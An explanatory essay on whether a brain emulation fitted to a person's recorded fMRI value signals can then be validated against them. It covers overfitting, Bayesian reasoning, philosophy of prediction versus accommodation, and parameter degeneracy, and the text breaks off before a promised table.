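# Calibrating a brain emulation to recorded value signals or reserving them as a test

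## What is an emulation, and what is a value signal?

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce the internal causal workings of a particular brain, not just its behaviour. Nobody has built one of a human being. Anyone who does will need a way to check that the emulation wants what the person wanted, and about as strongly. Brain recordings look like a natural way to do this, because neuroscientists can find activity in a person's scans that rises and falls with how much the person wants what is on offer.

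A woman might spend several hours in an MRI scanner choosing between sums of money, some available today and some weeks away. After her death, engineers build an emulation of her brain. Its simulated reward regions at first respond differently from hers to the same offers, so the engineers adjust the strengths of its simulated connections until the responses match her scans. Her motivation may have survived, but the engineers can't use this match as proof, because they adjusted the emulation to produce it.

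The case is hypothetical, so the relevant evidence comes from models of fly and worm nervous systems, whole-brain models fitted to human scans, statistics, and the neuroscience of decision making.

### Fitting a model and testing it

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches its target's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a model could pick the options the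 diarist would have picked without containing anything like the motivational processes that made her pick them.

Every such model has parameters, which are numbers that its equations need but do not supply, such as how strongly one neuron excites another or the voltage at which a neuron fires. Calibration, or fitting, means adjusting parameters until the model's output matches chosen recordings. Validation means comparing the model with evidence that was not used to build or adjust it. Verification means checking that the code solves the model's equations correctly, for example by halving the simulation's time step and seeing whether the results change. A model can pass verification and still be a poor model of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues call for "verification frameworks", they mean tests against behaviour and against the effects of disturbing a circuit, which are validation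 as defined here.

Functional MRI measures the BOLD signal, a slow change in blood oxygen that trails neural activity by several seconds and reflects it only indirectly. To compare simulated neurons with a scan, engineers therefore need a forward model, a set of equations that turns the simulated activity into the signal a scanner would have recorded. The forward model has parameters too, such as how quickly blood flow responds, and somebody has to measure, guess or fit them.

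Discussions of emulation do not always distinguish calibration from validation. Zanichelli and colleagues write in their introduction that recordings first serve to fit a model's parameters and that "the same recordings" then provide the benchmarks it must match. Shortly afterwards, they describe a stricter procedure, in which the finished network is tested against recorded activity that was not used for fitting. Linssen and Koene (2025) are similarly ambiguous in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. They propose a battery of tests covering a person's skills, define fidelity as how well the model's behaviour corresponds to the original's, and suggest that developers then optimise models for the highest fidelity. Any test used to guide that optimisation is part of calibration, so validation would need other tests.

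### How far emulation has come

Emulation starts from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has several. The fruit fly now has complete brain maps for both sexes. Google Research announced the map of the male brain and nerve cord in September 2026, calling it the largest brain map to date (*A connectomics milestone*). It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Only fragments of mammal brains have been mapped. As of 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues listed one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons, and about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

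Recording lags behind mapping. According to the same survey, no laboratory had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts recorded roughly 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the nervous system in the worm. Human-scale simulations have run on large computer clusters, but they used simplified neurons and were meant to test feasibility. The Allen Institute, a research organisation that contributed to the survey, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full fly and zebrafish emulations in three to eight years and a human one in a few decades.

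Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that even a finished connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the current that passes through them, their exact strength, their delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Electron microscopy, the usual way of mapping a connectome, also captures little about receptors, ion channels and chemical messengers. Modellers borrow the missing values from earlier experiments, guess them, or fit them. The engineers in the opening case would be adjusting these values.

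Models vary enormously in how much fitting they need. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes one that needed very little. It simulates 127,400 fly neurons, takes almost every value from the connectome or from earlier work, and leaves one parameter free, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving neuron's voltage. With each neuron type driven at 50 spikes per second, the model predicted that 11 of 106 types would make the fly raise its proboscis, the feeding organ. The researchers then activated each type with light in living flies. Ten of the 11 produced the movement, as did four of the other 95. The result is persuasive because one adjustable number leaves little room to fit 127,400 neurons to a desired answer. The wiring mattered too. After the researchers shuffled the connection weights at random, sugar-sensing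 neurons drove the feeding muscle's motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them with the true weights.

The model leaves out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. It missed Usnea, a type of neuron that matters for feeding in real flies, and a follow-up genetic experiment suggested that Usnea works through such signals. Dopamine, which is most closely associated with reward and wanting, is also a neuromodulator. So the wiring map is weakest in an area that an emulation of motivation could hardly do without, and engineers would be tempted to fill the gap by fitting the model to data.

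Newer fly models add bodies and more machine learning. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a news article in China Science Daily, describes a model that researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented in November 2026. They linked each of 96 leg muscles in a digital fly to the motor neurons that drive that muscle. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, the model's neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity patterns like those of live flies moving similarly.

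Agreement in behaviour alone is much weaker evidence. Brunton and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected a worm's connectome to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The simulated body walked like a fly. They built it as a warning, because the translator did all the learning and a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's brain. Their experiment concerns walking, not motivation, but the warning applies directly to any emulation with an adjustable component between the simulated brain and the data it has to match. Mineault found the same weakness in several of the popular fly-brain demonstrations of September 2026 and stated that nobody has uploaded a fly.

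### How researchers obtain a value signal

The opening case also includes a recording of a value signal, which is brain activity that rises or falls with subjective value. Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a particular person, and no instrument measures it directly. Finding a value signal takes four steps.

First, the person makes choices, often dozens or hundreds, between options such as 20 dollars today and 40 dollars in 30 days. Next, the researcher fits a choice model. For delayed money the usual one is hyperbolic discounting:

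V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and V is the value today. Each person has a discount rate k, and a higher k means less patience. With k = 0.02 per day, 40 dollars in 30 days is worth 40 / (1 + 0.6), or 25 dollars now, so someone with that rate should prefer waiting to taking 20 dollars today. With k = 0.05, the same offer is worth only 16 dollars, so they should prefer the 20 dollars today.

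People are not perfectly consistent, so the model usually includes a rule for turning values into probabilities. A common one is

P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(V − N)))

where N is the sum available now and s expresses how reliably the person takes the better option. If s is 0.4, a person who values the delayed offer at 25 dollars will turn down 20 dollars today about 88 percent of the time. Fitting means searching for the k and s under which the person's actual choices are most probable.

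In the third step the fitted k assigns a value to the delayed offer on every trial. Finally, the researcher regresses brain activity on those values. In simplified form, for one small patch of brain:

BOLD = b₁(V − average V) + b₂ + noise

The coefficient b₂ is the patch's average response to a trial, and b₁ is how much the response grows with each additional dollar of subjective value. A patch carries a positive value signal if its b₁ is reliably above zero.

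The signal therefore depends on the choice model from the start. If k = 0.02, 40 dollars in 30 days and 30 dollars in 10 days are both worth 25 dollars, so a value region should respond equally to them. If k = 0.05, they are worth 16 and 20 dollars, and the second should produce the larger response. The scans are the same in both analyses, but changing k, which is estimated from choices, changes what counts as a value signal.

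### What the studies found

Kable and Glimcher (2007) set the pattern for studies of delayed rewards in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*. They scanned ten people, chosen from twelve because their discount rates had stayed stable over two earlier sessions. After each paid session, participants rolled dice to select four trials and received the money from those trials on a debit card on the dates they had chosen. For each person, the researchers estimated k from the choices made in the scanning sessions, computed the value of every delayed offer, and ran a regression of the kind above at each of the first twelve time points in a trial.

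Activity rose with subjective value mainly in the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead), the posterior cingulate cortex (further back along the midline), and the ventral striatum (deep in the brain and central to reward). The effect appeared 6 to 10 seconds after the trial began, about when it would be expected given the slow BOLD response. An alternative analysis found the same three regions. It assumed a standard shape for the blood response, and so contained a simple forward model.

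In one control analysis, Kable and Glimcher replaced each person's discount rate with a single rate, k = 0.01. The medial prefrontal cortex still correlated significantly with the resulting values, but the posterior cingulate fell short of significance, and the ventral striatum no longer appeared among the listed regions. Part of the signal would therefore show up in a model of almost anyone who prefers more money sooner, which limits its use for identifying a person. To isolate the individual part, the researchers let k vary freely in the regression, found the rate that best explained each person's brain activity, and compared it with the rate from that person's choices. They repeated the comparison with brain regions selected by their response to amount or delay alone, so that the selection did not already depend on the person's k. They concluded that activity in the three regions tracks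 the value that a person's own choices reveal. However, the study had only ten volunteers, selected for steadiness, and some regions were left out of the comparison because no discount rate explained their activity significantly.

In the same data, the hyperbola described choices better than a simple exponential curve, but a mixture of two exponentials did about as well as the hyperbola. Even values computed from the simple exponential correlated with activity in the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, so the brain maps do not show which discounting formula is right.

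Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, asked whether the pattern holds across the literature. They gathered 206 functional MRI studies with a total of 3,857 participants, though the median study had only 17. Each study reported the coordinates where its effects peaked. For every point in the brain, the researchers calculated the share of studies with a peak within 10 millimetres and compared it with the share expected if the peaks were scattered at random.

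| Region | Studies in which activity rose with value (of 200) | Studies in which activity fell with value (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Striatum | 145 (72.5%) | 22 (28.6%) |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 112 (56.0%) | 12 (15.6%) |

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower part of the medial region that Kable and Glimcher reported. Other areas behaved differently. In the anterior insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, activity rose with value in some studies and fell in others. A region that responds to anything important, whether a large gain or a large loss, would produce this mixture, and Bartra and colleagues suggest that arousal or salience describes the activity better than value does.

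They then looked for areas that met all five of their conditions. Rising effects had to outnumber falling ones, and there had to be significant rising effects during decisions, on receipt of outcomes, for money, and for rewards like juice or music. Two areas passed, one in the ventral striatum and one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The posterior cingulate did not, partly because its effect during decisions missed the threshold in the 27 studies available. The prefrontal area was especially consistent during decisions, with peaks in 22 of those 27 studies, compared with 72 of 140 for the receipt of outcomes.

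These percentages are based on where studies reported effects, not on how strong the effects were. They also come from group averages, so they cannot guarantee a clear signal in any one person. A more recent meta-analysis, *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* (2024), found largely the same network for subjective value in tasks with delayed rewards. It also found much of that network active when people chose the smaller, sooner reward, which is one reason to doubt that the activity represents only value.

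Bartra and colleagues accepted a difference in value only where preferences, choices or ratings established it, and excluded cases in which the original researchers had inferred value from the brain activity itself. Otherwise, "this region tracks value" would have been true by definition. The same precaution applies to emulation, but relying on behaviour creates a problem for the engineers in the opening case. The woman's value signal consists of her scans interpreted using a discount rate derived from her choices. If the engineers fit the emulation to those choices, they have already used part of what defines the signal, even if they never look at the scans.

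## Why does a fitted signal stop being a test?

In the opening case, part of the match between the emulation and the scans is spurious, because an adjustable model fits some of the noise in the recordings used to adjust it. The rest may be real but still weak evidence, because the engineers could probably have adjusted an emulation with quite different wants until it matched the same scans.

### How fitting inflates a score

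Suppose the engineers have recorded one brain region's response on n trials. They predict each response as a weighted sum of p features of the trial, such as the amount of money and the delay. The p weights are the parameters, and the engineers choose the weights that make the average squared difference between prediction and recording as small as possible. If the responses really are a weighted sum of those features plus independent noise with variance s², the expected errors per trial are:

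Error on the fitted trials = s²(1 − p/n)

Error on fresh responses to the same stimuli = s²(1 + p/n)

Across n trials, the squared noise adds up to about ns². A model with p free weights can fit the noise in p independent directions, which removes about s² for each and leaves a squared error of about (n − p)s². On n fresh trials, the model can't predict the new noise, so the full ns² remains. The old noise also pushed the fitted weights away from their true values, which adds another ps². Dividing both totals by n gives a mean squared error of about s²(1 − p/n) on the fitted trials and s²(1 + p/n) on the fresh ones.

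With 200 trials, 50 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the fitted model's error is 0.75 on the trials used to fit it and 1.25 on fresh trials of the same stimuli. A model with the true weights would have an error of 1 on both. The fitted model therefore looks better than the true model on the fitted trials, even though it predicts fresh trials worse. Its error is usually higher still on new stimuli. If the features are normally distributed, the expected error is about 1.34.

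The same arithmetic holds when the features have nothing to do with the brain region and the recording is pure noise. Over 200 trials, fifty irrelevant predictors will still "explain" about 25 percent of the variance. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between prediction and recording, which many neuroscientists would consider a good result. On new responses, predicting zero every time would be more accurate than using the fitted model.

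Overfitting depends on the ratio of parameters to data. With 2,000 trials instead of 200, the two errors are 0.975 and 1.025, so the problem nearly disappears. In *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2013) fitted models to the spikes of up to 120 neurons in a salamander's retina as it responded to natural films. A model of 120 neurons had roughly 7,400 parameters, mostly one for each pair of neurons. But nearly two hours of recording in 20-millisecond steps supplied around 350,000 snapshots of the network, and the researchers saw no signs of overfitting.

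An emulation fitted to value signals would probably be at the other extreme, with millions of adjustable synapses and a few hundred trials. Once a linear model has as many parameters as trials, it can generally fit every data point exactly, so its fitted error is zero whatever the scanner recorded. The formula for fresh data no longer applies at that point. *What is overfitting* (2021), a philosophical discussion, discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy data exactly and still does well on new data. A perfect fit is therefore no reason to reject an emulation, but the engineers need other recordings to tell whether their overfitting is benign or catastrophic.

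### The gap in a current brain model

Large models of brain activity show the same pattern. In *BrainVista*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast functional MRI activity in people watching films. The model starts from a stretch of recorded brain activity, then runs on its own predictions while still receiving the film. The researchers scored it by the correlation between the predicted and recorded patterns across the brain 20 time steps ahead, where 1 is perfect. They fitted the model to training runs, used validation runs to choose between versions, and kept test runs for the final result. In one experiment with recordings from four people, they varied only the size of the forecasting component.

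| Model size | Training runs | Validation runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.218 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| Base | 0.261 | 0.205 | 0.209 |
| Large | 0.309 | 0.207 | 0.212 |

The training score rose by 42 percent from the small model to the large one, while the test score rose by 9 percent. The large model scored 18 percent higher than the base model on the training runs but only about 1 percent higher on the test runs, so the training scores alone would overstate its advantage. It also took more than twice the computing time. Extra recordings helped more than extra parameters did. When the researchers raised the number of training runs per person from 21 to 28, the base model's test score rose from 0.200 to 0.209.

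Yin and colleagues read the widening gap as a sign of diminishing returns and emerging overfitting, and they warn that three model sizes on one dataset do not establish a general law. The large model did not get worse on new runs, so its extra agreement with the training runs did no visible harm, but that agreement was a very poor guide to how the model would do elsewhere. The model predicts responses to films, not value signals, and they do not present it as a faithful simulation of a brain. An emulation could still get an inflated training score in the same way, as any sufficiently adjustable model can.

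### What a match is worth

Noise is only part of the problem. Even with noiseless scans, the engineers would need to know how likely a match was if the emulation had *not* preserved the woman's motivation. Bayes' rule shows why. In terms of odds, it is:

Odds after the match = odds before × P(match if faithful) / P(match if unfaithful)

Here "faithful" means that the emulation has preserved her motivation. The real probabilities are unknown, so this example uses invented ones to show how the rule works. Suppose a faithful emulation would match her scans after fitting with probability 0.95, and an unfaithful one with probability 0.90. A match then multiplies the odds that the emulation is faithful by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Engineers who started at 50 percent should now raise their estimate to about 51 percent.

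Suppose the engineers now compare the emulation with held-out recordings. A faithful emulation might match them with probability 0.8, and an unfaithful one with probability 0.1. A match would then multiply the odds that the emulation is faithful by eight, raising a 50 percent chance to 89 percent. If the engineers had started at 10 percent, a match with the fitted recordings would raise the chance to 10.5 percent, and a match with the held-out ones would raise it to 47 percent.

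The faithful emulation does worse on the held-out recordings than on the fitted ones, since noise and errors in the forward model will sometimes make it fail. The held-out recordings are still the better test, because the unfaithful emulation's chance of passing falls much further, from 0.90 to 0.1. Its chance on the fitted recordings is so high because the engineers kept adjusting it until it matched them, and because quite different parameter settings can produce nearly the same scans. Holding recordings back does not guarantee the drop to 0.1. If the held-out trials repeat the fitted ones, with the same offers in the same session, an unfaithful emulation will probably pass them too.

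A failure to fit is more informative than a success. With the same numbers, 5 percent of faithful emulations and 10 percent of unfaithful ones would fail to fit, so a failure halves the odds that the emulation is faithful, while a success raises them by only 6 percent. After a failure, the engineers know that something is wrong despite every effort to make the model agree, but they don't know where the fault lies. The wiring or the forward model could be wrong, or their search may have missed a good setting.

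### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have debated the same issue about scientific theories since the nineteenth century. A theory accommodates evidence if its author designed it to fit that evidence, and it predicts evidence if it fits without being designed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant.

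The age of evidence matters less to whether it can test a theory than the early debate assumed. Evidence is "use-novel" for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if everybody already knew about it. Astronomers knew of the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, yet philosophers commonly count it as a prediction of that theory, on the grounds that Einstein did not use it to construct the theory. Similarly, every scan of the dead woman is older than the emulation, but any scan the engineers have not used can still test the emulation.

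Engineers can use a scan without fitting parameters to it. Mayo (2014) describes double-counting as using data to construct or select a hypothesis that fits them, then using the same data again as evidence for it. If engineers build ten emulations without looking at a set of scans, then keep the one that matches those scans best, they have used the scans even though they never adjusted a synapse to fit them.

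John Worrall, who has done much to develop the idea of use-novelty, sees a theory as a core claim with free parameters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of the wave theory of light, whose core claim is that light is a wave and whose free parameters are the wavelengths of each colour. An experimenter can pass sodium light through two slits and calculate its wavelength from the bright and dark bands. If light is a wave, the bands support that particular wavelength, but they give no new support to the wave theory itself. If the experimenter then uses the wavelength to predict what happens with a single slit, a correct prediction supports both the wavelength and the theory.

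In an emulation, the core is the wiring and the equations, and the free parameters are quantities such as synaptic strengths. On Worrall's account, the woman's scans support the chosen strengths over others, assuming the rest of the model is right, but they do not show that it is. A held-out recording can test the rest of the model, as the single-slit experiment tests the wave theory of light.

Some philosophers have gone further and claimed that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued that such evidence had no chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson answered with a counterexample. Someone draws many tickets from an urn of black and white tickets, putting each one back, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as the share drawn. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built to fit them.

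Mayo makes a similar point with a class's test scores. A teacher who calculates the average from the scores has built the hypothesis to fit them, but the scores are still excellent evidence for it. Mayo says the complaint that a fit was assured "no matter what" can mean either whatever the data were or whether or not the hypothesis was true. The teacher would have found a fitting average whatever the scores were, but a false average would not have fitted these scores. For Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false.

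These examples work because nobody doubts the background model, for instance that drawing tickets samples the urn. If engineers knew that their emulation's wiring and equations were correct, and that only one setting of the synapses could produce the woman's scans, fitting would amount to measuring her synapses, and they could rely on the result. In the opening case they know neither. An emulation that got her motivation wrong might have matched the scans just as well, so the match is not a severe test in Mayo's sense.

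Few philosophers now take either extreme position. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, describes a family of widely accepted moderate views, on which successful prediction matters because it indicates something else that favours the theory. In Patrick Maher's example, one person predicts 100 coin tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Another watches 99 tosses, writes them down, and guesses the last. Their lists may be identical, but only the first person has given us reason to trust the hundredth entry, because only the first seems to have a reliable method.

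Hitchcock and Sober (2004) suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. They compare Penny Predictor, who builds a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, with Annie Accommodator, who has all the data before she begins. A theory's history is irrelevant if both propose the same theory, or if a judge can calculate how well each theory should do on new data. A judge who cannot see the theories, or how Penny and Annie built them, has reason to prefer Penny's, since her success suggests that she did not overfit.

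One way to do the calculation is the Akaike information criterion:

Score = log P(data under the best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. For the linear model described earlier, with known noise, k is exactly the expected difference between the log probability of the fitted data and that of fresh responses. So a judge can in principle correct for overfitting without holding back any recordings. This would be hard with an emulation because it is not obvious how many parameters to count. Anatomical measurements may partly fix some synaptic strengths, and others may barely affect the scan. Holding recordings back avoids the need to count parameters. The criterion also estimates accuracy only on similar data, and an emulation could predict more scans of the same kind very well even if its motives differed from the original's.

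Dellsén also argues that accommodation has an advantage over prediction. A scientist who has committed to a prediction has a motive to fake data that would confirm it, whereas nobody needs to fake data to build a theory around them. For an emulation, this is a reason to give the reserved recordings to someone other than the engineers, but it does not make the fitted match a better test of the emulation.

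### When the same data can do both jobs

The most direct challenge to holding data back comes from climate science. Aerosols, small particles in the air, cool the climate overall by an amount that is hard to calculate from physical principles. Modellers therefore adjust that amount until their models reproduce past temperatures. Many climate scientists say that matching those temperatures then cannot build confidence in the models. Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that by Bayesian standards it can.

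They treat a model with free parameters as a family of specific versions, one for each setting. Calibration means finding out which versions the data favour. To compare two whole families, a researcher averages over their settings:

P(data | model) = sum over all settings of P(data | setting) × P(setting | model)

The last term is how plausible each setting was before the data came in. The family with the higher average gains support, and the same calculation identifies its best settings. The calculation uses the data only once, so Steele and Werndl see nothing improper in it.

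The average can be very different from the best fit. Suppose a rigid emulation has four equally plausible settings, under which the woman's scans have relative probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. A flexible emulation has a hundred equally plausible settings, one of which gives the scans a relative probability of 0.9 and the rest 0. Engineers who look only at the best fit will choose the flexible emulation. But its average is 0.009, while the rigid one's is 0.2, so the scans favour the rigid emulation by about 22 to 1.

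Steele and Werndl find this kind of reasoning in a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, which compared climate models that included both natural and human influences with models that included only human ones. The versions that best matched the temperature record all included both influences. Harvey and Kaufmann also used the record to narrow the likely aerosol effect from a range of 0 to −3 watts per square metre to a range of 0 to −1.5. They had used the same temperatures to calibrate the models and to judge which kind of model was better.

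Using data twice in this way does not always favour one model. In another pair of studies, by Knutti and colleagues, two climate models reproduced past warming with the same range of plausible aerosol values. The warming record was used to calibrate both models and gave no reason to prefer either. Steele and Werndl add that if one model had needed much less plausible aerosol values, the record would have counted against it.

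The same reasoning could apply to two emulations that match the woman's scans equally well. If one matches them only with dopamine effects far outside the range measured in living brains, the scans are better evidence for the other. If the dopamine effects in both are equally plausible, the scans can't be used to tell which emulation has her motivation.

The engineers can use this argument only if, as well as reporting a good match, they specify the rival models, say how plausible each setting was before they consulted the scans, and estimate the average over settings. With millions of adjustable synapses, running enough simulations to estimate that average may be impossible. The engineers also have to be honest about what they already knew. Steele and Werndl give the example of a detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring found at the scene, and who therefore cannot cite the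 earring as further evidence against her. Similarly, if the woman's scans led the engineers to choose a particular reward circuit, the scans have already made that circuit more plausible, and the engineers should not count them in its favor again.

The engineers want to know whether this emulation has preserved her motivation, but the alternatives include every unfaithful emulation, even those nobody has thought of. Steele and Werndl call such a leftover possibility a catch-all, and accept that nobody can easily say how probable the data would be if it were true. They point out that using separate data does not remove this difficulty, and they are right, since the figure of 0.1 for unfaithful emulations was also a guess. Still, a low figure is easier to defend for a recording that had no influence on the model than for one the engineers spent months trying to match.

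### What a rigid model earns

Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, later identified a case in which Worrall's rule holds. They compare two formulas that predict a quantity z from x and y, one using y and the other y². Each has three free parameters and no noise term. Three data points fix the parameters of both formulas, and both then fit perfectly, so the fit gives no reason to prefer either. At a fourth point, which was not needed for calibration, the first formula predicts 10 and the second about 11.1. The measured value is 10, which refutes the second formula.

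Steele and Werndl credit Gerhard Schurz with a more general version of this idea, that fitting the actual data can support a model only if the model would have fitted some other possible data less well. They also note that some standard statistical methods give unused data a special role without forbidding double use. In cross-validation, for instance, a researcher repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest, so each data point is eventually used for both fitting and scoring.

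A match to the recordings used to fit a tightly constrained emulation can therefore still be some evidence that the emulation is faithful. Suppose an emulation of the woman were nearly as constrained as the one-parameter fly model of Shiu and colleagues, so that after fitting, a faithful version would match her scans with probability 0.9 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.3. A match would then triple the odds that the emulation is faithful.

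Engineers can get some idea of how flexible their emulation is by repeating the whole fitting procedure on false targets, such as the woman's value signals shuffled across trials. If the emulation matches the shuffled signals as well as the real ones, its match with the real ones is no evidence that the emulation is accurate. If it cannot match the shuffled signals, the engineers have ruled out only the most extreme flexibility, because the emulation might still be able to match the orderly value signal that another person's motivation would produce.

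## Can different motivations produce the same recordings?

Two people who want different things can produce identical value signals if nobody offers them a choice on which they differ. Suppose the woman in the opening case discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.02 per day. The emulation discounts exponentially instead, so each extra day of waiting removes the same fraction of a reward's value:

V = A × exp(−rD)

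Here r is 0.0157 per day. The two formulas give these values for 100 dollars:

| Delay | Value to the woman | Value to the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | $83.33 | $85.47 |
| 30 days | $62.50 | $62.44 |
| 60 days | $45.45 | $38.98 |
| 180 days | $21.74 | $5.92 |

If she only ever chose between money today and money in 30 days, the emulation values offers of any amount almost exactly as she did. It makes the same choices, and its simulated reward regions can reproduce her scans. But if both are offered 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in 180 days, the choice rule described earlier, with s = 0.4, predicts that she would wait about 99 percent of the time and the emulation about 16 percent.

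This is a case of degeneracy, in which many different parameter settings, or here different formulas, produce nearly the same recorded output. Ten thousand more 30-day trials would average out noise but would not distinguish the two formulas, because both predict the same responses.

Wischnewski, Jarre and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring dynamical whole-brain models in high-dimensional parameter spaces*, distinguish two versions of the problem. Parameters are structurally unidentifiable if even perfect data could not determine them, and practically unidentifiable if noise or other flaws in the data are what prevent it. Because the engineers' trials all used a 30-day delay, their problem is effectively structural. If the trials had used a mixture of delays up to 30 days, the problem would be practical. The two formulas never differ by more than about 2 cents on the dollar in that range, so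 the engineers could separate them in principle, but only with a great many trials.

### The same rhythm from different circuits

The woman and the emulation in this example follow different equations. Candidate emulations of a single brain might share their wiring and equations and differ only in their parameters, but degeneracy appears in that case too. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed this in a model of the pyloric network, a small group of neurons that drives stomach muscles in lobsters and other crustaceans. In the living animal, three types of neuron repeatedly fire bursts in a fixed order.

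The researchers reduced the network to three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron near a fixed voltage, and made five or six versions of each neuron. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits.

About 4 million of these, or 20 percent, produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then measured 15 features of the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters, such as how long each burst and gap lasts, and kept only the circuits that fell within the normal range on all 15. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent of the original set, which still included all 150 possible combinations of neurons.

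Circuits that matched more closely still differed widely. Prinz and colleagues picked three circuits with fast, medium and slow rhythms and found 534, 633 and 207 others, respectively, that were within 10 percent of them on every feature. In these groups, most synapses still varied across the whole range of strengths. But one synapse almost always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters, and the speed of the rhythm depended heavily on which pacemaker neuron the circuit contained. So a recording can provide a lot of information about some parameters but very little about the rest.

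Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulated circuits is the right way to learn how much real circuits vary. Their objection matters less for emulation than for lobster biology, because emulation engineers also work with simulated circuits, and the database shows directly that very different simulated circuits can pass the same demanding test.

### Why more of the same data may not help

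Three neurons might be a special case. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 17 published models of processes such as metabolism, cell signalling and the daily body clock. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters. For each model, they calculated how much the simulated behaviour would change if the parameters moved slightly from their published values.

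Parameters usually act in combination, and a simplified reward region shows how. Suppose its scanned response to an offer is

BOLD = g × w × V

where w is how strongly the simulated neurons respond to each dollar of value, and g is how much blood-oxygen signal each unit of their activity produces. The second number belongs to the forward model. An emulation with w = 1 and g = 4 gives exactly the same scans as one with w = 2 and g = 2. The scans fix the product of the two numbers and leave their ratio completely open. But the neurons in the second emulation respond twice as strongly to money, and if they also drive the regions that control effort, it might work much harder for the same reward. Trials at 180 days would not reveal this, because the product is the same at every delay.

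In a larger model, some combinations of parameters affect the output enormously and others hardly at all. Gutenkunst and colleagues call the first kind stiff and the second sloppy. Close to the best fit, the change in a model's behaviour is roughly proportional to

λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + λ₃x₃² + …

where each x is the distance moved along one combination of parameters, and each λ is the model's sensitivity to that combination. After N measurements, the remaining uncertainty about a combination is proportional to 1/√(Nλ).

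All 17 models were sloppy. In all but one, the largest λ was more than a million times the smallest, so the sloppiest combination was more than a thousand times as uncertain as the stiffest. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so engineers would need more than a million times as much data of the same kind to know the sloppiest combination as well as they already knew the stiffest.

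Gutenkunst and colleagues also calculated how precisely parameters could be estimated from abundant data. They assumed that each model was exactly right and that researchers had 100 times as many data points as parameters, each with a 10 percent error. For most of the models, many parameters remained uncertain by more than a factor of two. By the arithmetic of the previous section, that much data nearly eliminates overfitting, but degeneracy remains, so a model can predict new data of the same kind very well while its parameters are badly wrong.

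Sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that it would not arise in experiments designed to measure each parameter separately. In the reward-region example, a separate measurement of how blood flow responds to neural activity would determine g, and w could then be calculated from the scans.

### Thirty fits to the same person

Wischnewski and colleagues found something similar in models of individual human brains. They used scans of 272 healthy young adults who were resting in the scanner, and divided each brain into about 100 regions. Their model treats every region as an oscillator with its own natural frequency. Each oscillator pulls on the others, more strongly where the person's brain has more connecting fibres:

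change in phase of region i = 2πfᵢ + Σⱼ kᵢⱼ sin(delayed phase of j − phase of i) + noise

The model outputs a table showing how closely the activity of each pair of regions rises and falls together. The researchers searched for the parameters that made this table correlate best with the corresponding table from the person's scans. This search is calibration, although they call it validation, because they adjusted each person's model to the combined data from all four of that person's scanning sessions.

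In the simplest version, the researchers adjusted two parameters for the whole brain, the overall strength of the coupling and its delay. In the most flexible version, they adjusted 103, including a separate frequency for every region. The extra parameters improved the fit considerably, and the typical score doubled with one combination of search method and brain atlas. They then repeated every search 30 times per person from random starting points.

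For one person whose results are shown in detail, the 30 fits had very similar scores but differed in most other respects. The table below gives the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) as a percentage of the median.

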